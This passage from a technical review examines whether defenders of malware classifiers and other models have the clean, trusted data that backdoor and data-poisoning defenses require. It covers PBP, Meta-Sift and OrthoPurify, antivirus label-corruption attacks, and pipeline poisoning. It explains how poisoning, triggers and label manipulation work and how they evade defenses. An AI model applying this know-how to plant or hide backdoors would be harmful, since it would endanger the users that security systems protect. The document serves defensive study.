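This check does not need perfectly clean data. If 1% of a validation set is poisoned, measured accuracy can be wrong by at most about one percentage point, and a fall from 80% to 13% would still be obvious. Clean data matters more when the defender uses the set to choose a threshold, as in *SCR*, because a few triggered samples among 30 references could raise the threshold enough to let other poison through.

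A defender cannot rule out a backdoor by measuring a model's accuracy on a clean validation set, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary files. To find one, the defender has to modify the clean samples in ways that might trigger it. Neural Cleanse uses this approach.

### How common the assumption is

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defenses work on a model after training, 33% work during training, and less than 5% only clean the data beforehand. The focus on finished models helps explain why clean sets are so common, because a defender without the training data needs another source of examples.

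The survey records which resources each defense needs. Defenses commonly require auxiliary models, which are extra models that the defender must obtain or train. Many also need clean training data, a requirement that Abad and colleagues call unrealistic. Yet they assume that every defender has a trusted set of benign samples that were not used in training, and they call this assumption standard.

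The two positions are compatible because they concern different samples. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually can't get the data it was trained on, but they can collect new samples of the same general kind and check them. Abad and colleagues recommend this as more realistic than relying on clean samples of the original training data, provided the new samples have the same feature distribution.

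The distinction matters less to a company that trains its own classifier. It already has the contaminated training set, and it can add vetted files to that set or hold them back. BaDLoss needs its clean images in the training set so that their losses are comparable, while validation needs files that were held back. A company that wants to do both has to divide its clean set.

### Why researchers think defenders have one

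A common argument is that people can check a small number of samples even when they can't check them all. Alex and colleagues say that trusted workers could create a clean subset or select one from the data. Charikar and colleagues likewise think that a small, carefully checked set is often available when the rest of the data comes from crowdsourcing or unreliable sensors.

Checking by hand is a good way to get correct labels, but it is much less reliable for excluding clean-label poison, which is already labeled correctly. Even professional annotators missed most of the poison in the Meta-Sift test. Confirming that a program is harmless also does not show that it carries no trigger, because the triggered programs in this attack are harmless. Creating new samples avoids the problem, but writing a realistic business application is harder than taking a new photograph of a dog.

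Another argument is that some sources deserve more trust than others. Lukas and Kerschbaum give the example of platforms that restrict who can post, and *De-Pois* gives the example of creditworthy users. Using such sources deals with poison more directly, since an attacker who can't submit to a source can't plant anything in it. But the restriction may make the set less representative. For instance, programs from established publishers may be safe to trust but include little of the custom and obscure software that makes up much of a threat feed.

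Experiments rarely test either argument. Lukas and Kerschbaum define their trusted set as random samples from the same distribution as the clean training data, with true labels. The defender's set is therefore representative and free of poison, and only its size can vary. A company has to check whether its own files meet the same standard.

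## How large, how pure and how representative the clean set must be

In 2021, Severi and colleagues gave their defender a "small" clean set but did not say how small. In their 2024 defense paper, Severi and colleagues tested an existing repair method on security data and found that even a tenth of the training set was not enough clean data.

### Repairing a botnet detector

Selective Amnesia repairs a backdoored neural network in two stages. The defender first fine-tunes the model on clean samples with deliberately wrong labels until it forgets its ordinary task and the backdoor, then fine-tunes it on clean samples with correct labels until its accuracy recovers. These samples don't carry the trigger, so the model should relearn its task without relearning the backdoor.

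Severi and colleagues tested this repair on a network that detects traffic from Neris, a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under an attacker's control). The traffic came from the public CTU-13 dataset. Before the repair, a clean-label backdoor succeeded about 65% of the time. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data was too small to stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell to about 30%. With 10%, it fell further, but the attack still sometimes worked.

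In a training set of 600,000 files, such as the older EMBER set, 5% is 30,000 files. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

These results come from one attack on one network. Selective Amnesia was also a poor fit for the task, because it was designed for image problems with many classes. In a two-class problem each sample has only one possible wrong label, so Severi and colleagues had to adapt the method. A better adaptation might need less data. They did not try Selective Amnesia on decision trees.

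### A repair method for malware classifiers

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method designed for malware classifiers, again only those that are neural networks. The defender has the trained model and a small clean set that is representative of the training data, but has no access to the full training set, no control over training and no knowledge of the trigger.

Adding the trigger to a piece of malware makes some neurons in a backdoored model respond very differently, but changes little in a clean model. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this difference directly. However, the model's batch-normalization layers store the mean and variance of the signals that passed through them during training, and these values reflect the poisoned files as well as the clean ones.

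In the first phase, the defender uses the clean set to train a new network from scratch, minimizing

L = L_task + α·Σₗ (‖μₗ − μ̃ₗ‖ + ‖σₗ² − σ̃ₗ²‖).

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the mean and variance in layer l of the suspect model, and μ̃ₗ and σ̃ₗ² are those of the new network. L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the weight on imitation. The parameters with the largest gradients matter most for imitating the suspect model, so the defender marks them as likely carriers of the backdoor and then has no further use for the new network.

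In the second phase, the defender adds a little random noise to the suspect model and fine-tunes it on the clean set. On alternate passes, the defender reverses the updates to the marked parameters:

θ ← θ − η·m ⊙ ∇L_task,

where η is the learning rate and mᵢ is −1 for a marked parameter and 1 for any other. Reversing them on every pass would do too much damage to the model's ordinary accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on the 2021 attack against EMBER and on Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack on Android malware classifiers that protects a single malware family. The Android apps came from the AndroZoo collection. The clean set was 10% of the training data, or 60,000 files for EMBER and about 10,000 apps for AndroZoo.

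| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9%, 96.5% |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0%, 96.4% |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
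| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 98.6%, 96.6% |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

A large clean set was not enough by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on 60,000 clean EMBER files left the backdoor intact, and so did four other fine-tuning methods. On AndroZoo, the methods compared with PBP gave inconsistent results. One of them reduced attack success to 0.01% at a 2% poisoning rate, lower than PBP did, but left it at almost 99% at a 1% rate.

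PBP's fall in accuracy on EMBER more than triples the number of errors. At a 1% poisoning rate, a test set of 200,000 files would produce about 2,100 errors before the repair and about 7,000 after. Severi and colleagues point out that false alarms are especially harmful for security companies because they interfere with customers' normal work. If many of the new errors are false alarms, a company might be unwilling to ship the repaired model.

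In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues say that 1% of the training data is enough to cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%. The EMBER results are far from that, even with ten times as much clean data, and only one of the AndroZoo results is below 1%. In the slides for their conference talk, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) compare clean sets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% and describe PBP as more effective and stable than its rivals across these sizes, though a stable method can still let through one triggered file in six.

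The slides also show that the clean set doesn't have to be balanced. The method worked with as few as four malware samples for every 100 benign ones, although more malware improved the results.

### When 64 samples are enough

The amount of clean data needed also depends on what else the defender has. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, removed backdoors with only 64 clean samples. Their models take an image and a question as input and answer in text. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on poisoned data so that its answer includes "you have been hacked lol" whenever the image contains a trigger. The defender can download the original public model and compare its weights with the fine-tuned ones, and the backdoor must lie in the difference.

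Their method, OrthoPurify, has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the change, ΔW = W_suspect − W_original.
2. Fine-tune the original model on the 64 clean samples for eight steps, to see how honest training would change the weights.
3. Compare the ten main directions of the two changes. Mark any direction in the suspect model's change that lies more than 50° away from its closest match in the clean one.
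4. Remove the marked directions, W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW·D·Dᵀ, where the columns of D are those directions.

This reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of six attacks, two models and two tasks. In a smaller test with four attacks, eight clean samples were enough. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean samples left one attack succeeding 98% of the time.

A malware company that trains its classifier from scratch has no clean original model to subtract. It could use last year's model, but only if it were sure nobody had poisoned it. For a company without a trusted earlier model, the best evidence on malware classifiers comes from PBP, which used clean sets of thousands of files.

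### How much poison a clean set can contain

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defenses that rely on a clean set by adding some poisoned or mislabeled samples to that set.

| Defense | What it does | Size of clean set | Bad samples in it | Result with a pure set | Result with the impure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisoned images | 100 | 1 | Caught 99.95% of poison | Caught 3% |
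| MNTD | Tells backdoored models from clean ones | 1,000 | 10 | Score of 99.9 (guessing scores 50) | Score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor | 1,000 | 30 | Attack success 19% | 63% |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor | 1,000 | 8 | Attack success 13% | 82% |
| MW-Net | Trains despite wrong labels | 100 | 20 | Accuracy 91% | 82% |

Without any defense, attack success in the two removal tests was 97%, and accuracy in the wrong-label test was 70%.

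A single poisoned image in the clean set was enough to make the frequency detector useless. The detector learns from that set what an untouched image looks like, so a poisoned image there leads it to treat the trigger as normal. I-BAU repairs a model much as Neural Cleanse does, but adds its estimated trigger to fewer of the clean samples. Zeng and colleagues think this is why a small number of truly poisoned samples can outweigh the ones carrying the estimated trigger.

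Only the I-BAU result supports Zeng and colleagues' summary of these results as a sharp decline with less than 1% poison in the clean set. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit with 20% wrong labels. The table also gives only one contamination level per defense, so it shows levels that are too high but not which levels would be safe.

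### Drawing a clean set from the feed

The easiest way to get a representative set is to draw files at random from the training data. But in the 2021 attack about 2% of the benign files were poisoned, so a random sample of 250 would contain five poisoned files on average and have a 0.6% chance (0.98²⁵⁰) of containing none.

Suppose a reviewer checks each file, catches 90% of the poisoned ones and never rejects a clean one. Each file drawn now has a 0.2% chance of being poisoned and getting past the reviewer. Across 250 files, the expected number of missed files is 0.5. The chance of missing none is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the company would still have about a 39% chance of having at least one poisoned file in its clean set.

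| Share of poison the reviewer catches | Expected poisoned files left from 250 | Chance of none left from 250 | Chance of none left from 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 14% | 4.3 | 1.3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 55% |

A larger set is therefore much less likely to be completely pure. If the benign half of a PBP-sized clean set (30,000 files) came from the feed, a reviewer who caught 90% of the poisoned files would miss about 60.

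Whether that matters depends on the defense. The set would be about 0.2% poisoned, which is below every level at which the five defenses failed in the test by Zeng and colleagues. A defense that averages over many samples might cope with this, but one that a single bad sample can mislead would not. Adding more files would only increase the risk that it fails.

The proportion of poison in a small set depends heavily on chance. Two poisoned files out of 250 make up 0.8%, the level at which I-BAU failed. The chance that a set of 250 contains at least two is 96% without a reviewer and 9% with a reviewer who catches 90% of poisoned files.

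### How well people recognize poison

The 14% row in the table comes from a test of human inspectors by Zeng and colleagues, who recruited 48 people from three data-labeling companies. The researchers prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. They assigned each set to three inspectors, who saw no other set. The inspectors viewed each image with its label on a web page and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

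The inspectors caught about 92% of poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both the image and the label. But when the attacker had changed only the image, they missed over 86%, which is the figure *SAGE* cites.

The inspectors also rejected about 9% of the clean images on average. If that rate held for clean-label attacks, inspectors given 900 clean and 100 poisoned images would approve about 818 clean ones and 86 poisoned ones. The approved set would be 9.5% poisoned, compared with 10% before inspection.

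All this evidence comes from people judging 32-pixel-wide images by eye. A malware analyst has better tools and can read a file's feature values exactly. But to catch 90% of the poisoned files, the analyst would have to look for signs of a trigger as well as check that each program is harmless.

Automated tools were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues used each of five outlier-detection methods to select the images that looked least suspicious. None consistently produced a clean set, and some did worse than random selection. In one test, a clean-label attack called Narcissus had poisoned a tenth of a class, and one method chose only poisoned images from that class. That method uses the trained model to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then picks the training images closest to it. The backdoored model had probably learned to treat the trigger as typical of the class.

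### Sifting out a clean set automatically

Zeng and colleagues then built their own tool, Meta-Sift, on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It looks for a way of splitting the training data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other:

B* = argmax_B Σ_{z∉B} L(θ*(B), z), where θ*(B) = argmin_θ Σ_{z∈B} L(θ, z).

B is the part of the data used for training, z is a labeled sample, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss. B must contain at least half the data, so the method assumes that most of it is clean.

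Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead. A small second network sets the weight according to how badly the model does on the sample. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass.
2. Go through the data once more in batches, adjusting the weighting network and then training the model on the weighted samples.
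3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds to get five pairs of networks, called sifters.
4. Give each sifter a copy of every image that has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred, and record the weight it assigns.
5. Average the five weights and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, this sifting method produced a set of 1,000 poison-free images in each of the twelve attack settings, in under ten minutes of computing time. It also succeeded when 40% of the attacked data was poisoned. Similar tests on traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet gave the same result. The defenses worked about as well with sifted data as with clean data. Against one attack on a traffic-sign model, I-BAU cut attack success to 11% with a sifted set and 13% with a clean one, but left it at 97% with a set drawn at random from the contaminated data.

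Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as the defender asks for more samples. Zeng and colleagues put the safe limit at roughly 5% of the dataset, which is enough for most of the image defenses they discuss but less than the 10% that Nguyen and colleagues used for PBP. Meta-Sift also fails when half the data in the attacked classes is poisoned. In that case, about 12% to 32% of the images it selected from those classes were poisoned, depending on the attack.

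Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Meta-Sift works. One adds faint noise to each poisoned image so that a model trained on clean data classifies it easily. Another adds noise that makes sifters trained on the original data give the poisoned images high weights. Those sifters then selected only poisoned images from the attacked class. But the defender trains new sifters on the altered data, and in every test these still selected 1,000 clean images.

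This is less reassuring for clean-label backdoors, because the tests included only one, Narcissus, and the noise mostly destroyed it. Its success rate fell from 100% to 6% with the first kind of noise and 10% with the second. Meta-Sift was therefore never tested against a disguised clean-label backdoor that still worked well. BadNets, a simpler attack that changes labels, kept a success rate of around 90% under both kinds of noise, so the tests are better evidence about attacks of that type. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether someone could design a successful attack on their method.

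A malware company could not use Meta-Sift's random cropping and rotation, which make sense for images but not for a list of 2,351 file features. Without these random changes, the largest pure set Meta-Sift could extract from CIFAR-10 in one test fell from around 5,000 images to 280. The company would have to find other changes that disturb a trigger but leave a program's features recognizable.

The other problem is that a model trained on clean files might confidently classify the poisoned ones as benign, which would give them a low loss and a high weight. The poisoned files are real benign programs with correct labels, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that the attack they reproduced picks trigger values consistent with existing benign files. Meta-Sift handled Narcissus, which also leaves labels unchanged, but on traffic signs it could safely extract only about half as many images as under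 an attack that changed labels. Meta-Sift was tested only on images, so its performance on malware is uncertain.

### Clean data from a different source

A clean set taken from restricted sources instead of the feed can be unrepresentative, and sifting can cause a milder form of the same problem. Zeng and colleagues suspect that their sifting tool tends to select consistent, easily recognized samples, so a sifted set might contain few unusual programs.

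Yang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch. They took models with two different backdoors, both fine-tuned to caption images from the COCO collection, and repaired them with clean samples from four sources. Attack success was 0% in all eight cases, but the quality of the captions varied. The table gives caption scores based on comparison with captions written by people, where higher is better.

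| Source of the clean samples | Caption score, BadNet attack | Caption score, TrojVLM attack |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| COCO, same kind of data | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k, different images | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| COCO with much shorter captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2, a question-answering task | 119.3 | 108.6 |

OrthoPurify removes any direction of change that the clean samples don't account for, which is probably why the repair withstood the mismatch. None of the four sources contains the trigger, so OrthoPurify removes the backdoor whichever source it uses. But a poorly matched source also fails to account for some of what the model legitimately learned about captions, and the repair can remove that too.

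Defenders cannot reliably predict how much quality the model will lose from how different the clean data looks. Of the three mismatched sources, question answering is the furthest from captioning, yet it reduced quality the least under one attack and the most under the other.

The mismatch test used the standard 50° threshold and attackers who ignored the defense. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained a backdoor to stay close to the directions that clean training would produce. At 50°, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time across most of the range where the backdoor worked, and the defender had to lower the threshold to 20° to stop it. With a badly matched clean set, more of the model's legitimate learning would probably lie beyond 20°, so lowering the threshold that far could reduce caption quality more.

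Mismatch could affect a malware filter in a similar way. Suppose 10% of the benign files in a feed are custom business programs and the clean set contains none. A filter that deletes any file that doesn't resemble the clean set might remove all 6,000 poisoned files along with 30,000 custom programs that the classifier needs in order to avoid false alarms.

A mismatch between the clean references and the real data can also let poison through in methods such as *SCR*, whose threshold depends on how much the references differ from one another. If the references are more varied than the real data, the threshold will be too high and some poison will fall below it. If they are too similar, the threshold will be too low and the filter will delete unusual clean samples.

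In PBP's malware experiments, the clean files came from the same datasets as the training files, so the results don't show how much mismatch between the two a company can tolerate. The slides give results for different ratios of malware to benign software, but a clean set can also differ from the training data in age. A clean set that experts vetted last year may still be free of poison, but it contains none of the software released since.

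## Whether security companies really have trusted data

The claim that security companies have a trusted clean set rests on part of one sentence. In 2021, Severi and colleagues said the assumption suited their setting because "security companies often have access to internal, trusted, data sources". They gave no figures or source. But two of the four authors worked on the paper while at FireEye, a security company with its own malware classifier, so they were well placed to know what data such a company keeps.

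Data is internal if the company holds it, and trusted if someone has good reason to think it is clean. A company can hold a lot of internal data that nobody has ever checked. For the sentence to justify giving the defender a clean set, five things have to be true:

1. The company has data of its own, which did not come from the threat feed.
2. Attackers can't get files into that data.
3. Its labels don't depend on the antivirus verdicts that come with the feed.
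4. It resembles the training data.
5. There is enough of it for the defense.

If a company had an 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, and those chances were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all. The chances probably aren't independent, since a company rich enough to employ analysts is likely to meet several of the conditions.

### Data of its own

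Large security companies have several sources of data besides feeds. Their analysts examine suspicious files, their incident-response teams collect files from customers after break-ins, and their products send back reports, called telemetry, on what they find on customers' computers. Severi and colleagues also describe companies adding small sets of vetted files to the data they buy.

Some evidence of what data companies hold comes from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. In one exercise, researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested a detector of malicious web traffic by building a stand-in for the company's production model. They trained it on a dataset similar to the production one and got similar performance, so the company evidently had plenty of data.

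In another exercise, from 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's own malware classifiers. Kaspersky's product extracts features from files on the customer's computer and sends those features to a classifier on the company's servers. A company with millions of customers could collect a huge amount of data this way. But features are hard to vet without the original files, and MITRE's account doesn't establish that Kaspersky trains on what it receives.

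A company that has to buy its millions of training files from a feed can still have a few thousand vetted files of its own to use as trusted data. The defender in the 2021 paper needs only this smaller set.

Smaller or less experienced companies are less likely to have trusted data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Companies that were less mature in their use of AI tended to use more public data. The participants were recruited through LinkedIn, social media and online communities for AI practitioners, not specifically from security companies, so the result is only indirect evidence about companies that build malware classifiers.

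### Keeping attackers out

The same survey offers the best evidence that outsiders have trouble reaching a company's training data. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners whether third parties could access this data, and found that companies often restricted it. They conclude that poisoning researchers tend to assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of the data. They give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which is less than most academic attacks need.

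This is less comforting for malware classifiers, because Severi and colleagues typically used a rate of 1%. The survey also distinguished third-party access from access within the company, and it counted clients as within the company. So a security company whose customers send in thousands of files a day could correctly answer that third parties have no access to its training data. Grosse and colleagues caution that they measured only public access and that the real opportunities for attack may be larger.

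An attacker can become a customer. In the Kaspersky exercise, the researchers worked out which features the classifier used by taking apart the software that runs on customers' computers, and any customer could try the same.

Telemetry can contain an attacker's files even if the attacker never tries to poison anything, because security products run on the computers that attackers target. MITRE records a 2022 case in which Norton's researchers found, in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, phishing pages with brand logos altered to fool image classifiers. The pages got past the system's check for brand impersonation, but other parts of the system caught them. The alterations were meant to avoid detection, but a company that trained on those logs without checking them would have trained on an attacker's work. In their 2024 defense paper, Severi and colleagues list network monitoring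 and crowdsourced feeds as ways for attackers to manipulate training data.

Clean-label poison would be harder to notice because the poisoned files are harmless. The 2021 paper suggests that an advanced attacker might write new software to suit the trigger instead of altering existing programs. If that software were free and useful, customers might install it, and the company might then add it to the clean set because telemetry showed a popular program that had never caused trouble. The attacker would not need to break into anything, though none of the recorded cases involves an attack like this.

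A company could limit its clean set to software from established publishers and check each publisher's digital signature. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe when the publisher signed it. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in signed updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, and the security company FireEye was among the customers that installed them. MITRE describes an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a preview version on Linux could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of the library's real components. A company that labeled files by their source could have recorded either piece of malware as benign.

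Attackers may also be able to reach stored data directly. A company that trains in-house controls the training process, but someone can still tamper with the files beforehand. In 2020, researchers found that a misconfigured private code repository at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, let anyone register for an account. The repository contained keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. In 2023, Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders make changes. Both cases show that outsiders may be able to reach data a company considers private, though neither involved a known attack on malware training data.

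A company can still make some files very hard to poison by buying programs directly from their publishers, installing them on new computers that have never been online, and copying the files from there. An attacker would then have to compromise the publisher. But this method works best for well-known commercial software, which is only a small part of what a classifier has to recognize.

### Labels that don't come from the feed

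A company that labels its internal files with the same antivirus products as the feed will repeat the feed's mistakes. Suppose five products each have a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a file. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 1 in 10, even though the company still sees five matching verdicts.

Antivirus products are not fully independent, because VirusTotal shares their verdicts among the companies that make them. EMBER2024 counts only unrelated companies, but those companies can still learn from the same shared results.

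#### The VirusTotal case

The best-known real incident involving these labels is the VirusTotal ransomware case, which NIST lists and MITRE's collection describes in more detail. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many samples submitted through VirusTotal in a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings, had code that was 74% to 98% similar, and shared the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make variants of one original file. Some of the variants didn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware.

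The case is poorly documented. MITRE's record dates it only to 2020, lists the attacker as unknown, credits McAfee's team and gives no references. It doesn't name the ransomware or give the number of samples. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account almost word for word and adds no evidence.

The record supports only the conclusion that someone flooded the service with artificial variants and that the ransomware label spread to files that could not work as ransomware. It doesn't identify a model that learned anything wrong or establish that the person intended to poison one. NIST describes the aim as getting the ransomware family misclassified, but MITRE's record gives no motive. Still, a company that used those verdicts to label its own archive would have copied the errors into it.

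#### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested a deliberate attack on antivirus labels. Many antivirus products look for specific patterns of bytes, whereas a machine-learning classifier usually uses features from the whole file. A very small change to a file can therefore reverse an antivirus verdict while barely changing the features the classifier uses.

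The attacker slightly alters a copy of a piece of malware so that antivirus products consider the copy benign, then produces many variants of that copy. A company that trains on these files teaches its classifier that files very similar to the original malware are benign. The original can then get past the classifier without any trigger. The attack also works in reverse, by getting altered copies of a harmless program labeled as malware so that the classifier blocks the original.

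Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows files, 13 antivirus products and eight classifiers that represent files in six ways. On average, they turned a malicious verdict into a benign one in 91% of attempts. The reverse worked in 86% of attempts on ten of the products, but they found no effective method for the other three. Avast and AVG, which have the same owner, changed their verdicts from malicious to benign at the same rate, 99.12%, which suggests that their verdicts should not count as independent.

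For the main experiment, the researchers chose 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs as targets. They labeled altered copies of these targets with either Microsoft Defender alone or all 13 products together. With all 13, a copy counted as benign only if every product labeled it benign. The table gives the share of original targets that the classifiers then got wrong.

| Altered copies per target | Share of the training set poisoned | Targets misclassified, Defender labels | Targets misclassified, 13-product labels |
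|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 98% | 92% |

The 0.06% poisoning rate that Yang and colleagues emphasize in their abstract is the rate for each target. Attacking all 60 targets at once required 3.7%. A single target does seem to need only 0.06%, because when the researchers attacked two files separately at that rate, all eight classifiers misclassified both. The files were the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product.

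Ordinary performance barely changed, with the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct, falling by at most 0.15 percentage points. Six existing defenses helped little. With labels from all 13 products, they reduced the share of misclassified targets from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

On VirusTotal itself, the attack worked for harmless programs but typically not for malware. Altering 30 harmless programs raised the average number of products that flagged them from 0 to about 26, more than enough for a malicious label under the EMBER2024 rule. Altering 30 pieces of malware lowered the average from 52 to 29, which would still leave a typical file labeled as malware. In 2021, Severi and colleagues thought that an attacker could not possibly control labels based on several antivirus products. The VirusTotal test suggests they were too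 confident about harmless files, but it doesn't show that an attacker can get malware labeled benign there. The researchers also didn't test whether the false labels would last through a waiting period like EMBER2024's, during which antivirus companies might correct their mistakes.

Yang and colleagues recommend that companies record where each sample came from and keep public submissions separate from trusted internal collections. They also advise treating antivirus verdicts as only one piece of evidence, and checking doubtful files in a sandbox, by hand or against trusted internal labels. They assume that a company has such labels, and they leave testing the advice to future work. The advice would help most at a company whose analysts reach their own verdicts before looking at anyone else's.

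### Resembling the training data

One clear advantage of internal data over a feed is that much of it comes from the computers the classifier will protect. If a company's customers are mostly banks, its telemetry will contain a lot of banking software, while a public feed may contain very little.

But each internal source favors certain kinds of files. An incident-response team mostly brings back malware and whatever tools the intruders used. Harmless files that are easy to trust tend to come from large publishers. Researchers who need benign files also use files from large publishers. Yang and colleagues took theirs from widely used commercial applications and from Windows itself. Such collections leave out the custom programs and unusual builds that a company needs a feed to cover.

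Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a defender whose trusted data resembles the training data perfectly. They merged two collections of Windows files, one of which was EMBER2024, and divided the result into four parts:

- 40% was the defender's private training set;
- 20% was the incoming feed;
- 20% was an "oracle" set for training a filter to check the feed;
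- 20% was for the final test.

The filter consists of three classifiers trained on the oracle set. One classifies files by their byte distribution, one by their text strings and the libraries they use, and one by their structure. The defender accepts a file from the feed only if all three agree on it.

The paper calls the attack "gray-box" because the attacker uses features similar to the defender's but doesn't know the defender's data or model. The attacker adds parts of harmless programs to malware until a stand-in classifier classifies it as benign, then submits it to the feed. To measure the damage, the researchers trained the defender's classifier on these files with benign labels.

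| Training data | Malware caught | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Threshold for flagging a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Lightly altered malware, 2.85% poison | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Heavily altered malware, 6.73% poison | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

Lightly altered malware did the most damage, raising the share of malware that the classifier missed from 5.3% to 14%. The classifier flags files that score above a threshold, and part of this increase may have come from that threshold being much higher after poisoning. The chance that the classifier would score a random piece of malware above a random harmless file stayed at about 99.2%, so it could still tell the two apart. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost detection, but with more false alarms.

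Training on the altered files did no noticeable harm when they kept their correct malware labels. The false labels caused the damage, so a company with a trustworthy way of labeling its data would have been safe from this attack.

The filter rejected 95.6% of the heavily altered files, and the structural classifier alone rejected 94.2%. Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural classifier was also good at spotting the light alterations, which did more damage, but they don't give a rejection rate for those files. The filter kept only 84.5% of the clean data. If a feed delivered 100,000 clean files a day, the company would have to discard 15,500 of them or send them to analysts. At ten minutes per file, checking them would take more than 300 full-time analysts.

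These results are weak evidence about whether a real company has the right data. The oracle set was clean because the attacker in the experiment had no way to poison it, and it resembled the feed because both were random parts of the same collection. The experiment was also small, with only 12,500 files, which would make the oracle set about 2,500, and a single round of poisoning.

Another of their results may indicate how much the source of the data matters. The attacker's stand-in classifier, trained only on public EMBER2024 data, caught 77% of the malware in the final test, while the defender's caught 95%. The stand-in also produced fewer false alarms and used a different learning algorithm, so the difference in data can't explain the whole gap.

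### Having enough of it

Some defenses need a clean set that would take one analyst years to check. But a large company could have ten analysts check 30,000 files in about three months, at ten minutes per file.

The set would start to go out of date immediately. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, so 30,000 files is about 77 minutes' worth of new malware. A company wouldn't need to check every new sample, but its analysts would have to keep checking and adding recent files alongside their other work.

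Grosse and colleagues note that companies adopt a defense only if it costs less than the damage they expect from an attack, or C < p·L, where C is the cost of the defense, p is the probability of an attack and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, so that checking 30,000 files for a trusted set, at 10 minutes each, costs $500,000. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance of a successful poisoning attack each year, the set pays for itself within a year only if an attack would cost more than $50 million.

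Nobody has a good estimate of p, since the most famous case may not have been an attempt to poison a model. But a company can also use vetted files to measure false alarms and check its suppliers' labels. If it would pay for the files for these purposes anyway, using them against poisoning costs little extra.

### What changed between 2021 and 2024

In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues wrote that the availability of clean reference data is "not to be taken for granted". They argue that someone who needs clean images or text can collect them from the internet or pay crowd workers to check them, but finding out whether someone has tampered with security data can take complex analysis by much more expensive experts. Severi and colleagues accept that some defenders do have a clean set.

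Only Severi and Alina Oprea worked on both papers. None of the FireEye researchers worked on the second, and its other authors were at Northeastern University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Peraton Labs and a US Army laboratory. The second paper covers network traffic classifiers as well as malware classifiers, so it applies to many organizations that are not antivirus companies.

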